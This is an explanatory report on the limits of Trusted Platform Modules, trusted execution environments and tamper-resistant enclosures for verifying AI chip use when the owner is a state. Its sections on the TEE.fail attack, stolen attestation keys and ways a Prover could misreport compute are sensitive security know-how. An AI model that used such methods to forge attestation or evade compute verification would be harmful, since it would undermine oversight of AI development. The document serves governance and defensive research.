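# Why Trusted Platform Modules fall short against states in AI chip verification

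## What a TPM proves and what AI chip verification needs

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor, usually a separate chip on a computer's motherboard, that holds cryptographic keys and signs reports of what software the computer started with. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, writes the TPM standard. Several proposals for checking how companies and governments use AI chips, the data-centre processors such as Nvidia GPUs that train and run large AI models, would rely on TPMs or similar hardware. Whether this would work depends largely on who is trying to cheat. In an office laptop, a TPM protects a firm from thieves and malware. Under an international agreement, the party with a motive to falsify an AI chip's reports owns the building where the chip is kept, and that party may be a state.

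The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) designed the TPM in response to the malware of the late 1990s. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) explains that antivirus software cannot reliably verify itself, because malware running with the same privileges can switch it off. A computer therefore needs a place outside its main memory to record what software it has run. The TCG also wanted the part to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so it settled on a passive chip that only answers commands. The current version of the standard, version 185 of the TCG's *TPM 2.0 Library*, dates from March 2026. It adds keys meant to withstand quantum computers (TCG, *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks*, 2026), but a TPM still reports on its computer in the same way.

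### Why verify the use of AI chips

One reason to verify AI chips is export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in late 2024 its officials had no reliable way to learn who held a chip after export. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Because officials cannot see where chips go or how they are used, the controls also restrict harmless buyers.

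The other reason is a possible agreement between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot check that rivals do the same. It calls the party that makes claims about its chips the Prover, which can be a company or a government, and the party that checks those claims the Verifier, which can be a government body or a third party. The paper covers only activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, roughly what it takes to train a leading model.

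A limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is about the simplest rule such an agreement could contain. Regulators have already used compute thresholds to decide who must report. US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

### Attestation step by step

Remote attestation is a signed report from a device about its hardware and software, which someone elsewhere checks. On a computer with a TPM it begins at power-on. The main processor starts with a fixed piece of code, and before that code hands control to the next piece, it computes the next piece's hash: a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the input changes. The firmware measures the bootloader in this way, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system. Each measurement goes to the TPM, which folds it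 into a special register:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. If the register starts at 0 and the machine loads three pieces of software with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, the register ends at H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃). Loading a different kernel, or the same three pieces in another order, gives a different final value. Malicious code that loads late cannot remove its measurement from the register, because the measurement was added before the code ran. The computer also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements, and the Verifier can replay the log to check whether it produces the value in the register.

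To obtain a report, the Verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The TPM hashes the register values together with the nonce and signs the result. The TCG calls this signed result a quote. The Verifier checks the signature and compares the registers with the values that acceptable software would produce. The nonce prevents the Prover from reusing an old quote.

A TPM records what software started, whether or not it is acceptable, but does not stop bad software from running. With secure boot, the device checks a signature on its system software and will not start anything unapproved. Secure boot alone, however, gives a remote Verifier no signed evidence to examine.

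### When the Verifier may believe the report

A valid signature proves little unless the Verifier knows what kind of device holds the key. Each TPM contains a secret random seed, from which it derives an endorsement key that is effectively unique to that chip. The manufacturer can supply a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) acknowledges that without a certificate from someone the Verifier trusts, the key is no more trustworthy than one anybody could generate in software.

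For privacy, the TPM usually signs quotes with an attestation key that is separate from its endorsement key. A certificate authority can link the two keys by sending a challenge that only the holder of the endorsement key can decrypt. The TPM releases the answer only if the attestation key is loaded in the same chip. The attestation key signs only hashes that the TPM itself computed, and the TPM checks that outside messages don't imitate its own reports. A Prover therefore cannot write a false quote and have the chip sign it.

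All this gives the Verifier grounds to believe a quote if four conditions hold:

- The signing key is secret. Anyone who extracts it can sign whatever register values they like.
- The first measurement is honest. No earlier code checks the code that measures first, so the Verifier has to take it on trust. The TCG's term for such a component is a root of trust: its misbehaviour would go undetected. Osborn and Challener want this code completely write-protected, since a modified version could send the TPM the fingerprints of good software while loading something else.
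- The TPM sits in the machine it describes. A genuine TPM could send genuine quotes about the wrong computer. A second document, the platform certificate, vouches for the physical connection.
- The measured software determines the behaviour in question.

Certificates help the Verifier trust the key, the first measurement and the physical connection. They do not show whether knowing which software was measured is enough to answer the Verifier's question. For AI chips it usually is not, even when nobody has tampered with anything.

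### An example: staying below a training limit

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a company with 10,000 AI chips claims to have stayed below the limit. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster performs 10¹⁹ and reaches the limit after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days at full speed. The Verifier asks for a quote from the TPM in every server. All the signatures are valid, and all the registers match approved firmware and an approved operating system. But the register values would be the same whether the cluster had trained one model for 60 days or for 200.

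The TPM reports on the host, the ordinary server that feeds work to the AI chips. The chips have their own processors, memory and firmware, and the TPM does not monitor the arithmetic they perform. The host could also measure its GPU driver and the training program before loading them. The Verifier would then learn which program the server had loaded, but not how long it ran or on how many chips.

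Secure boot on the AI chip itself would come closer to what verification needs. If the chip starts only with approved system software, that software can log what the chip does. Baker and colleagues propose that the software sign certificates linking a trained model to the code and data that produced it. Their design needs a secure boot that the Prover cannot disable without leaving evidence, and it benefits from a private key that the Prover can neither read nor overwrite. The chip vendor normally approves the software, but Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer that authority to the Verifier.

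To verify a compute limit, the chip needs a way to count computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes meters that track clock cycles or some other sign of computation, a key pair unique to the device for signing the readings, and, ideally, a trusted execution environment (TEE) to collect them. A TEE is a part of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine by isolating or encrypting a region of memory. It also measures the program it loads and signs a report, much as a TPM does. Cloud companies sell access to TEEs on rented servers as confidential computing. Nvidia's H100 GPU has a version with its own identity key and its own measured firmware, so a Verifier can get a report from the GPU as well as from the host. A TEE could also let the Verifier run an agreed test on a model without the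 company handing the model over.

A TEE's report still mainly describes a program's state at launch. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that an operating system compromised after launch could alter files and settings. The operator could also run something else in a second protected environment on the same machine, and neither environment could see the other. Small gaps matter because, by Gloria Z's rough arithmetic, 1% of the capacity of 10,000 such chips yields 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed.

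A training run's total is the sum of the counts from every chip used, so a company can also understate it by leaving some chips out. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the Verifier needs to know how the company configured the cluster and which devices it included. Signatures on individual counts, however secure, don't provide this information.

The security of the counts also depends on where the chip keeps its keys. A hardware security module (HSM) is a component or device that handles only keys and other security functions, and this simplicity makes it easier to defend. Baker and colleagues interviewed security experts, who often said that HSMs would improve AI chips. As of 2025, Nvidia's GPUs instead had a security processor with broader duties.

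### When the owner is the attacker

Most uses of a TPM serve the computer's owner. Microsoft's BitLocker ties a disk's encryption key to the register values, so the disk stays locked if malware has changed the firmware or bootloader. A company can use quotes to admit only its own unmodified laptops to its network. The owner wants the report to be accurate, and the attacker is an outsider.

Confidential computing partly departs from this, since the customer distrusts the company that operates the server. But its designers worried mainly about software attacks and relied on cameras and locked cages to prevent physical tampering. Some commercial products are also designed to resist their owners. CNAS mentions video games that use a TPM to prevent cheating, and iPhones that refuse unauthorised applications. A state has much more to gain from defeating a compute check than a player has from cheating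 at a game, because it might then train a powerful model in secret, and it can spend far more on the attack.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, another MIRI paper, Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the Prover is a government colluding with all of its domestic companies, and owns and operates the hardware. On that assumption, there seems to be much less reason to believe a quote. The chip that holds the secret key is on the Prover's premises, as are the code that takes the first measurement and the wiring between the TPM and the rest of the machine. Even the certificate is doubtful, because anyone who can certify a vendor's keys can in principle produce valid reports of any measurement without having a chip, as Gloria Z points out for TEEs. If China were checking American data centres full of American chips, it would have little reason to accept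 an American vendor's certificate as proof.

TPMs have certified protection against some physical attacks. But CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, 2024) warns that commercial security hardware is generally not built to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to it. How much stronger it needs to be depends on which of the report's three settings applies: minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. Roughly, the owner in a minimally adversarial setting has little reason to tamper, like a domestic company on good terms with its regulator. A covert adversary will cheat if it expects to stay hidden, and an open adversary no longer cares whether anyone finds out.

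A state with a motive to cheat belongs in the covert context if it still values the agreement, and in the open context otherwise. In the covert context, exposure would harm the state, so Cankaya applies a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. The Verifier may therefore be able to deter cheating without checking every chip. If a Prover has altered 100 chips out of 10,000, and inspectors examine 300 at random with a test that never misses, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. CNAS therefore thinks that tamper-evident chips, which show an inspector that someone has interfered with them, could be enough where occasional inspections are possible.

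The rule makes the Verifier's position look somewhat stronger than it is. A state can practise on copies of the equipment in private and attack the real installation only once its method works reliably. It can also blame a failed check on a malfunction, which makes getting caught less serious unless both sides have agreed beforehand how to tell a fault from an attack.

Inspections don't help against a state that has smuggled chips past export controls, because no inspector will ever visit. Such a state is an open adversary that can attack the chips as often as it likes, and the chips' own protections have to withstand those attacks. A treaty member can become an open adversary overnight by expelling the inspectors, because it will still have the chips it ran under inspection.

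## How far existing designs resist someone who holds the hardware

The TPM's designers considered that its owner might attack it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025) sets out what a TPM for PCs must withstand to earn a security certificate. It lists physical attack among 16 threats, and the attacker may be "a hostile user". A certified TPM must resist probing and manipulation, and must shut down when it detects a physical attack or operating conditions outside its normal range. It must also not leak secrets through its power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. The profile assumes only that someone has installed and configured the TPM correctly, not that anyone guards the computer.

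A TPM offers some protection against its owner. It is tamper-resistant, meaning that tampering costs more than some attackers, but not all, can spend. Its certificate roughly indicates how much an attacker would need to spend.

### What the certificate covers

The profile calls for two grades from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. EAL4, the overall grade, reflects how thoroughly a laboratory examines the design, the documentation and the manufacturer's working practices. The Trusted Computing Group chose it as suitable for ordinary commercial products whose developers follow good practice and accept some extra cost for security. AVA_VAN.4 is the grade for resisting attacks. Under the evaluation method in the Common Criteria (2022), the laboratory plays an attacker with a given "attack potential", which is Moderate for AVA_VAN.4 and High for AVA_VAN.5,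 the top grade.

Attack potential is a score for the effort an attack takes. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains how to calculate it for smart cards. European laboratories probably score TPMs in much the same way. Evaluators give points for time, expertise, inside knowledge of the design, the number of sample chips, equipment, and any specially unlocked samples the attacker needs. They score the attack once for developing it and once for repeating it on another chip, then add the two scores. A chip resists Moderate attackers if the easiest attack that works scores at least 25 points, and High attackers if it scores at least 31.

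Suppose one expert spends two months developing an attack on a TPM from public information, with custom-built equipment and a handful of sample chips. Another expert with the same equipment can then repeat the attack in under a week per chip.

| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it on another chip |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 (one to four months) | 4 (under a week) |
| Expertise | 5 (one expert) | 4 (one expert) |
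| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Sample chips | 0 (fewer than ten) | 0 (fewer than ten) |
| Equipment | 5 (custom-built) | 6 (custom-built) |
| Unlocked samples | 0 (none needed) | not scored |
| Total | 15 | 14 |

The attack scores 29. A laboratory that found it could still grant AVA_VAN.4 but would have to refuse AVA_VAN.5. If the attack needed several different kinds of custom-built equipment, it would score 33, and the chip could pass even AVA_VAN.5. Either attack is well within the means of a government laboratory.

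A higher grade would help, but the Verifier can't learn much from any grade about what a state could do. ENISA expects testing a new chip from scratch at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months, while a state could give a whole team several years. *Scheme Note 22*, guidance for evaluators from Sweden's defence materiel agency (FMV), mentions a category above High, called Beyond High. Evaluators need to report only those remaining weaknesses that are one category harder to exploit than the grade they are testing for, because they typically fail to recognise the hardest ones. An AVA_VAN.4 evaluation therefore need not mention a Beyond High attack, even if a state could carry it out.

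Moderate attackers are still capable by everyday standards. A draft European standard, iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), describes the attackers at both grades as having "significant resources and skills". A certified TPM is probably strong enough for a regulator checking a domestic company that has little to gain from tampering.

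### The rest of the computer

The certificate covers the TPM's hardware, its firmware and its instructions for use. The evaluation ends when the manufacturer delivers the chip to the computer maker, so it excludes the motherboard, the main processor's firmware and the wiring between the parts. The Trusted Computing Group relies on those parts to supply the measurements, so a Prover who can alter those parts may not need to open the certified TPM.

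The TPM's firmware can also change after certification. The TPM accepts only authentic updates from its vendor, but the new firmware may not be certified, so a Verifier would have to check which version each TPM is running.

A TPM can be a separate chip, called a discrete TPM, or a program in a protected part of a processor that also does other work, called a firmware TPM. Both answer the same commands, but a firmware TPM is at most as hard to attack physically as the processor that hosts it. A certificate for a discrete TPM does not cover a firmware TPM, so a rule that only required every server to "have a TPM" would not set a level of protection. Certification also does not guarantee security. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's TPM, despite its high security certification, in the attack known as TPM-Fail.

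### TEE.fail and the vendors' replies

For AI chips, the TEEs in server processors matter more than the TPM, because Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs relies on them. But their vendors offer less assurance against physical attack than the TPM's certification provides.

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. It requires physical access to a server and equipment that costs under $1,000 second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at around $170,000, and TEE operators had often argued that such attacks were practical only in well-equipped laboratories. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that a hobbyist could now manage it. Their results differ by vendor:

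- On Intel processors, they extracted a key that underlies attestation, from a machine that had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status. With that key they could sign any report they liked, on any processor, with no TEE running at all.
- On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer that the TEE isolates from the rest of the server. These were the software's own keys, not AMD's attestation keys. The researchers' announcement, which The Hacker News (2025) quoted, accordingly claims attestation keys only "in some cases".
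- On Nvidia GPUs, they passed off an attestation from one computer as if it came from another. They could then run AI workloads without any TEE protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation check.

The Nvidia result is probably the most serious for AI chip verification, because the researchers did not have to extract a key from the GPU. They used a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The check relied on the server's processor to confirm that the GPU was in that server, and the stolen Intel key let the researchers forge the processor's attestation. A Prover could use the same gap to show the Verifier a GPU that follows the rules while training a model on others.

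Intel acknowledges in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6. It considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope, meaning that it does not design the product to stop them. AMD gives the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, both companies responded the same way to two similar earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

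This position is defensible in the cloud market, where customers can reasonably expect the operator not to attack its own machines. A treaty Verifier can't expect that of the Prover, and would be relying on a protection that neither vendor claims to provide.

The vendors' position had not changed by 2026. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in its current processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some blockchain networks that use TEEs have responded by checking that a processor is inside a secure cloud facility, or by accepting only processors from a list of machines known to be in safe places. These checks help establish whether an untrusted party holds the hardware. In AI chip verification, the Verifier already knows that the Prover holds it, so the checks would help only if someone other than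 the Prover secured the room, or if the machines sat in an enclosure that the Prover could not open unnoticed.

### How far a stolen key reaches

The harm from a stolen key depends on how many devices share it and on what else the Verifier checks. A TPM's endorsement key belongs to a single chip, so at the rate in the scored example, forging quotes for 100 servers would take a Prover up to 100 weeks with one set of equipment, or ten weeks with ten sets. That would deter most criminals, but a state would have the resources to do it.

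Keys shared across a system are far more dangerous than keys unique to one device. ENISA gives the example of a smart card that holds only its own keys, in a system that deactivates them within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week is useless against such a card. If the card holds a key that the whole system uses, an attack can be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the danger of shared keys on Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all relied on one master key. They extracted a key from one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which gave them access to the confidential data of the entire network.

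The Intel key in TEE.fail came from one machine, but a thief could use such a key to vouch for any number of machines if the Verifier accepts any genuine Intel key. When the Verifier receives a report signed with the key, it can tell that Intel vouched for the key, but not which processor produced the report.

The Verifier can close this gap by recording one key for each declared device. Two machines reporting under the same key would then look suspicious, and a key from an undeclared machine would be useless. But a Prover can still use an extracted key to lie about the device it came from, which may be all it needs to evade a compute limit. If it has extracted the keys of 1,000 declared chips, it can report that those chips spent the month on permitted work while they were training a forbidden model. Checking the keys against the Verifier's records would not reveal the lie, because each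 key would belong to a declared chip and appear only once.

Revocation, in which the vendor or the Verifier declares a key invalid, has a similar problem. It works for bank cards largely because the cardholder wants to stop the thief and reports the loss. A Prover that has extracted keys from its own chips will not report it. Checking the machine's status would not have exposed the Intel forgery either, because the machine was up to date and fully trusted.

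If the Verifier learns that a key was stolen, it has to doubt every earlier report signed with that key unless it can establish when the theft happened. Issuing a new key doesn't fix the hardware, so on a processor vulnerable to TEE.fail, the Prover could extract the replacement in the same way.

### What a state adds

Six researchers carried out the TEE.fail attack with cheap equipment. A state could spend far more and would have opportunities that no university laboratory has.

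A state may have influence over the companies that supply the chips. Baker and colleagues point out that the Verifier may not trust the companies that designed and made them, especially in an agreement between the United States and China. A designer or factory could introduce a weakness before the chip reaches a data centre. TPMs have a similar problem. The Trusted Computing Group allows the manufacturer to load the secret seed from which the TPM derives its endorsement key, instead of having the chip generate it. A manufacturer that did this could keep a copy of the seed, and a government with enough influence over the manufacturer could then forge quotes without attacking any chip. Baker and colleagues think that extensive disclosure of chip designs, together with checks that the finished hardware matches them, might deal with untrusted suppliers.

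A state Prover would also control the site. It could work on the machines without interruption, and it would run the surrounding networks and software. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident security cameras against physical attacks and more secure design against digital ones. The cameras could help considerably, since TEE.fail requires someone to work on the server by hand, but they would not help against a weakness already in the chip when it arrived.

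How easily a state could use these advantages depends partly on how well the chips have been tested, and outside testing appears to be limited. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024. As of 2025, Nvidia had no bug bounty program to pay outsiders who report flaws. Companies that do have one rarely pay more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. A government that wanted to defeat a treaty would surely pay more, and it would not tell the vendor about the flaws it bought.

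Leading AI chips had no dedicated HSM in mid-2025, and adding one would not guarantee security. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that researchers had broken every HSM they managed to get. Another said it was very difficult to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. This conflict is greatest when the same chip has to run the AI workload and verify it, because better security can then slow or delay the main product.

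In the early and middle 2010s, people regularly bypassed secure boot on their own iPhones. Baker and colleagues quote a CNAS finding that, by 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones whose operating system had not been updated for several years. An iPhone's owner holds the device and may want to defeat its restrictions, so a determined company can evidently make such attacks hard. But the comparison covers only public methods, and a state would keep its own secret. Apple can also fix software flaws with updates, whereas vendors usually cannot fix a hardware flaw once they have made the chip.

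Baker and colleagues say the existing mechanisms in AI chips may prove secure enough, but they think that without a major effort the chips are more likely to have unfixable flaws that a Prover could exploit, especially where the mechanism is complex or changes often. They wrote this in July 2025 and applied the same analysis to the server processors that work alongside AI chips. Three months later, the TEE.fail attack confirmed their concern about the processors. It is still unknown whether something simpler, such as secure boot on the AI chip itself, is secure enough. Paying capable outsiders to attack it would be a good way to find out.

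## Enclosures that reveal, resist or respond to tampering

A secure enclosure is a sealed case around hardware, built so that anyone who reaches inside leaves traces or triggers a response. It can protect the memory and wiring as well as the processor, which matters because the TEE.fail attack worked from outside the processor. Companies have sold small secure enclosures for decades, mostly to guard encryption keys. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off far more heat and a data centre may hold tens of thousands of them.

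O'Gara and colleagues distinguish four kinds of protection:

| Term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | An inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has tampered | Clear resin full of reflective particles, whose positions the inspector has on record |
| Tamper-resistant | Tampering costs more than some attackers can spend | A certified TPM |
| Tamper-responding | The device reacts to tampering, for example by erasing its keys | An IBM cryptographic coprocessor, which is a type of HSM |
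| Tamper-proof | Tampering is beyond the means of every relevant attacker | None known where the attacker is a state |

*Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, from bunnie studios, uses a warranty sticker over a screw as its basic example of tamper evidence. The sticker stops working once the attacker has a spare. The resin in the table comes from MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). To hide a break-in, an attacker would have to rebuild the resin with every particle in its old position.

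*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) agrees with CNAS that tamper evidence is enough for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. It is not enough for promises about future use, because a state could expel the inspectors, leaving nobody to see the broken seals. For those promises, the enclosure itself has to disable the chip when someone tampers with it.

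### Detecting an intrusion

A common detector is a conductive mesh, a fine track that winds back and forth through the enclosure's wall. A circuit inside keeps measuring the track's resistance or capacitance. If a drill cuts the track, the reading changes and sets off the alarm.

Radio sensing monitors the space inside the enclosure instead of its wall. A transmitter sends out radio waves, and a receiver records how they reflect off the contents. Opening the lid or inserting an object changes the reflections. Petrie and Aarne point out that tests of one prototype used only metal probes, so it is unclear how well the prototype would detect other materials.

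Some attacks leave the enclosure wall intact, so designers can add sensors for temperature, voltage, radiation and laser light. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network in which any sensor can trigger the response on its own, so that an attacker cannot succeed by disabling just one.

A sensor that works in the laboratory may still protect a real product poorly. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor complain that recent research on detecting tampering rarely discusses implementation errors or the wider security design.

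### What certified enclosures do

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware and software, has four levels. At level 3, a device needs a strong case or a hard coating, and must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door. It might not detect a hole drilled through the case. At level 4, tamper detection must surround the device completely, so that a break-in from any direction will very probably trigger immediate erasure. The device must also shut down or erase its keys if the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range.

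IBM's coprocessors meet level 4 with a mesh around the circuit board, resin that holds it in place, and a battery-powered circuit that erases the keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on the market, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM coprocessor. The makers publish little about how the protections work, so outsiders can't easily judge them.

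Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think states can probably compromise the best current enclosures. They find it hard to estimate the cost per device, which a Verifier would most want to know. A state that spent a year opening one enclosure would gain little from a single AI chip, but a state that could open one a day would be a serious problem.

O'Gara and colleagues recommend levels 3 and 4 only as a model for AI hardware. A standard for AI chips would need extra requirements, including protection against leaks through power use and electromagnetic emissions.

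### Protection when the power is off

A mesh can detect tampering only while it has power, so an attacker could wait until the chip is in a warehouse or on a lorry, or unplug it.

One answer is a battery inside the enclosure that keeps the sensors running. If the battery runs low, the device has to erase its keys while it still has the energy, since otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to run out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using capacitors to supply this energy. They also suggest large batteries outside the protected space, with smaller ones inside that give technicians some time to replace the outer ones. But a chip that spends too long in storage could still destroy its keys.

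The other answer is to derive a key from the enclosure. No two meshes come out of the factory exactly alike, and the differences are random enough to serve as a secret. Engineers call a component used in this way a physically unclonable function (PUF). When the device starts, it measures the mesh and computes a key K from the result m. It stores its signing key s only in encrypted form:

K = derive(m), stored value = Encrypt(K, s)

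If someone drills through the wall while the power is off, the next measurement differs from m, so the device computes the wrong key and cannot recover s. The key derivation has to tolerate small changes in the measurement, such as those caused by temperature, but not the change caused by a drill hole. PUFs built from ordinary memory cells are already common, but they do not protect the rest of the chip in this way.

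An enclosure-derived key protects the device without a battery, but it has limits once the device is running:

- Deriving the key may take seconds, while an active sensor responds in milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose that the same circuit derive the key at start-up and then switch to monitoring the mesh.
- The key has to pass through the chip's wiring, where a capable attacker might read it. Designers would need to arrange the parts so that nobody could reach that wiring without first damaging the mesh.
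- A chip that has lost its key can still compute unless it needs the encrypted data to operate. The manufacturer could encrypt the firmware, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a state would need to obtain a copy only once, perhaps from a single rogue employee, to unlock all its chips.

### From erasing a key to disabling the chip

Erasing the signing key stops the Prover from using it to forge reports. The chip can still do arithmetic, but it can no longer produce signed proof of what it has computed. In a covert setting that may be enough, because a declared chip that stops reporting gives the Verifier a reason to inspect it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly send a signal that all is well, and that the Verifier investigate any chip that misses one.

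An open adversary has no reason to care about missing reports, so the response has to stop the chip from working. The enclosure could erase calibration values that the chip needs for its connections. It could also use a charged capacitor to send a damaging voltage through the chip, a method that Petrie and Aarne consider suitable for existing hardware. Alternatively, the chip could contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny switches that a high voltage closes permanently. The chip would work only with the right ones open, but its designer would have to plan for this from the start.

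*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the protection through the chip itself, using thousands of independent security blocks that each check for a valid licence before the chip may run. An attacker who got through the enclosure would still face thousands of separate checks.

### The flexHEG design

The most developed proposal for AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing the AI chip, its memory and a small guarantee processor inside one enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that pass between them. It encrypts outgoing data and signs claims about the chip's work. Combined claims from many enclosures could certify that a company trained a model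 with less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount.

If someone breaches the enclosure, the tamper system wipes the secrets on both processors, including the signing key. The owner or the parties to an agreement could also configure the system to blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The tamper system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Without that separation, a rival government that found a software flaw might be able to destroy a country's AI chips.

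FlexHEG would address two weaknesses of existing attestation. Its guarantee processor can observe the AI chip's own work, which a TPM cannot. Sealing the chip in the same case as the processor that attests to it would also make it much harder to use the TEE.fail method of attesting to a GPU in a different computer.

The guarantee processor could be much less powerful than the chip it monitors. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take about 1/192 of the chip's power. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of that chip's computing capacity.

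Two rival states would both have to trust the device, so Petrie and colleagues want the design open source and the supply chain monitored to each side's satisfaction. Petrie and Aarne add that an enclosure could hold three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would decide by majority vote. A state that controlled only one manufacturer could not then falsify the result.

Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand highly motivated states. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

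### How many chips an inspector has to check

Tamper-evident enclosures are simpler to build, and probably need neither a battery nor a means of disabling the chip. But they work only if someone looks at them. Suppose the Prover has altered a share f of its chips, and an inspector who examines an altered chip recognises it with probability q. One random inspection then exposes the Prover with probability fq and fails to with probability 1 − fq. The chance that n inspections find at least one altered chip is about

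1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ

The earlier example, with 1% of the chips altered, 300 inspections and a 95% chance of detection, assumed that q = 1, as MIRI does in its post. If the inspector recognises only half of the altered chips examined, the chance falls to 78%, and getting back to 95% takes about 600 inspections.

These figures hold only if the inspector chooses the chips at random, has access to every chip, and gives the Prover no time to swap altered chips for clean ones. The Prover must also be unable to replace the seals unnoticed.

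The last assumption behind the 78% figure, that each altered chip gives the inspector a fresh chance to notice something, is the most doubtful. A state that had learned to copy a seal perfectly could probably do it on every chip. If there is a 50% chance that the state has such a method, and the inspector otherwise never misses, the chance of detection with 300 inspections is only about 48%. More inspections could never raise it above 50%. The Verifier would do better to improve the seals or use several different kinds, so that forging one kind is not enough. Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that people could apparently defeat, though they doubt anyone could do this across a large part of a data centre without getting caught.

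More thorough inspections also help, but each takes longer. MIRI's post describes methods ranging from a quick look at the outside to X-rays and taking components apart. Inspectors could give most of a data centre a superficial check, whereas opening a server takes it out of service. In the example above, 100 perfect inspections give a 63% chance of detection, but 300 inspections that each have a 50% chance of recognising an altered chip give a higher one. If the seals were copied perfectly, however, superficial checks would find nothing, and only thorough ones might succeed.

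A Prover can lower its risk of being caught by altering fewer chips. If it alters 0.1% of them, 300 perfect inspections have only a 26% chance of finding one. But it also gets less computation. At the rate Gloria Z estimated, ten hidden chips would need almost three years to reach the threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, and inspectors could return many times in that period.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

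Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power chips. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and an enclosure has to release all of that heat without giving an attacker a way in. A protective layer between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The enclosure could also contain the cooler, but air or liquid would then have to cross the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, a closed loop could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

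Repairs make it harder to choose the enclosure's size. A case around a whole server or rack would be quicker to develop, because it needs less adaptation to a particular chip. But a technician may need to open it whenever something inside breaks, and Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open it after sealing. If, for illustration, each chip had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a case with eight chips would have a 34% chance of at least one failure, and a case with 72 chips, the number in one of Nvidia's current racks, would have about a 98% chance. The manufacturer could include spare chips and leave the broken ones in place. This is easier where all the chips connect through central switches than in a grid like Google's, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Large cases also give an attacker more chips for each successful break-in.

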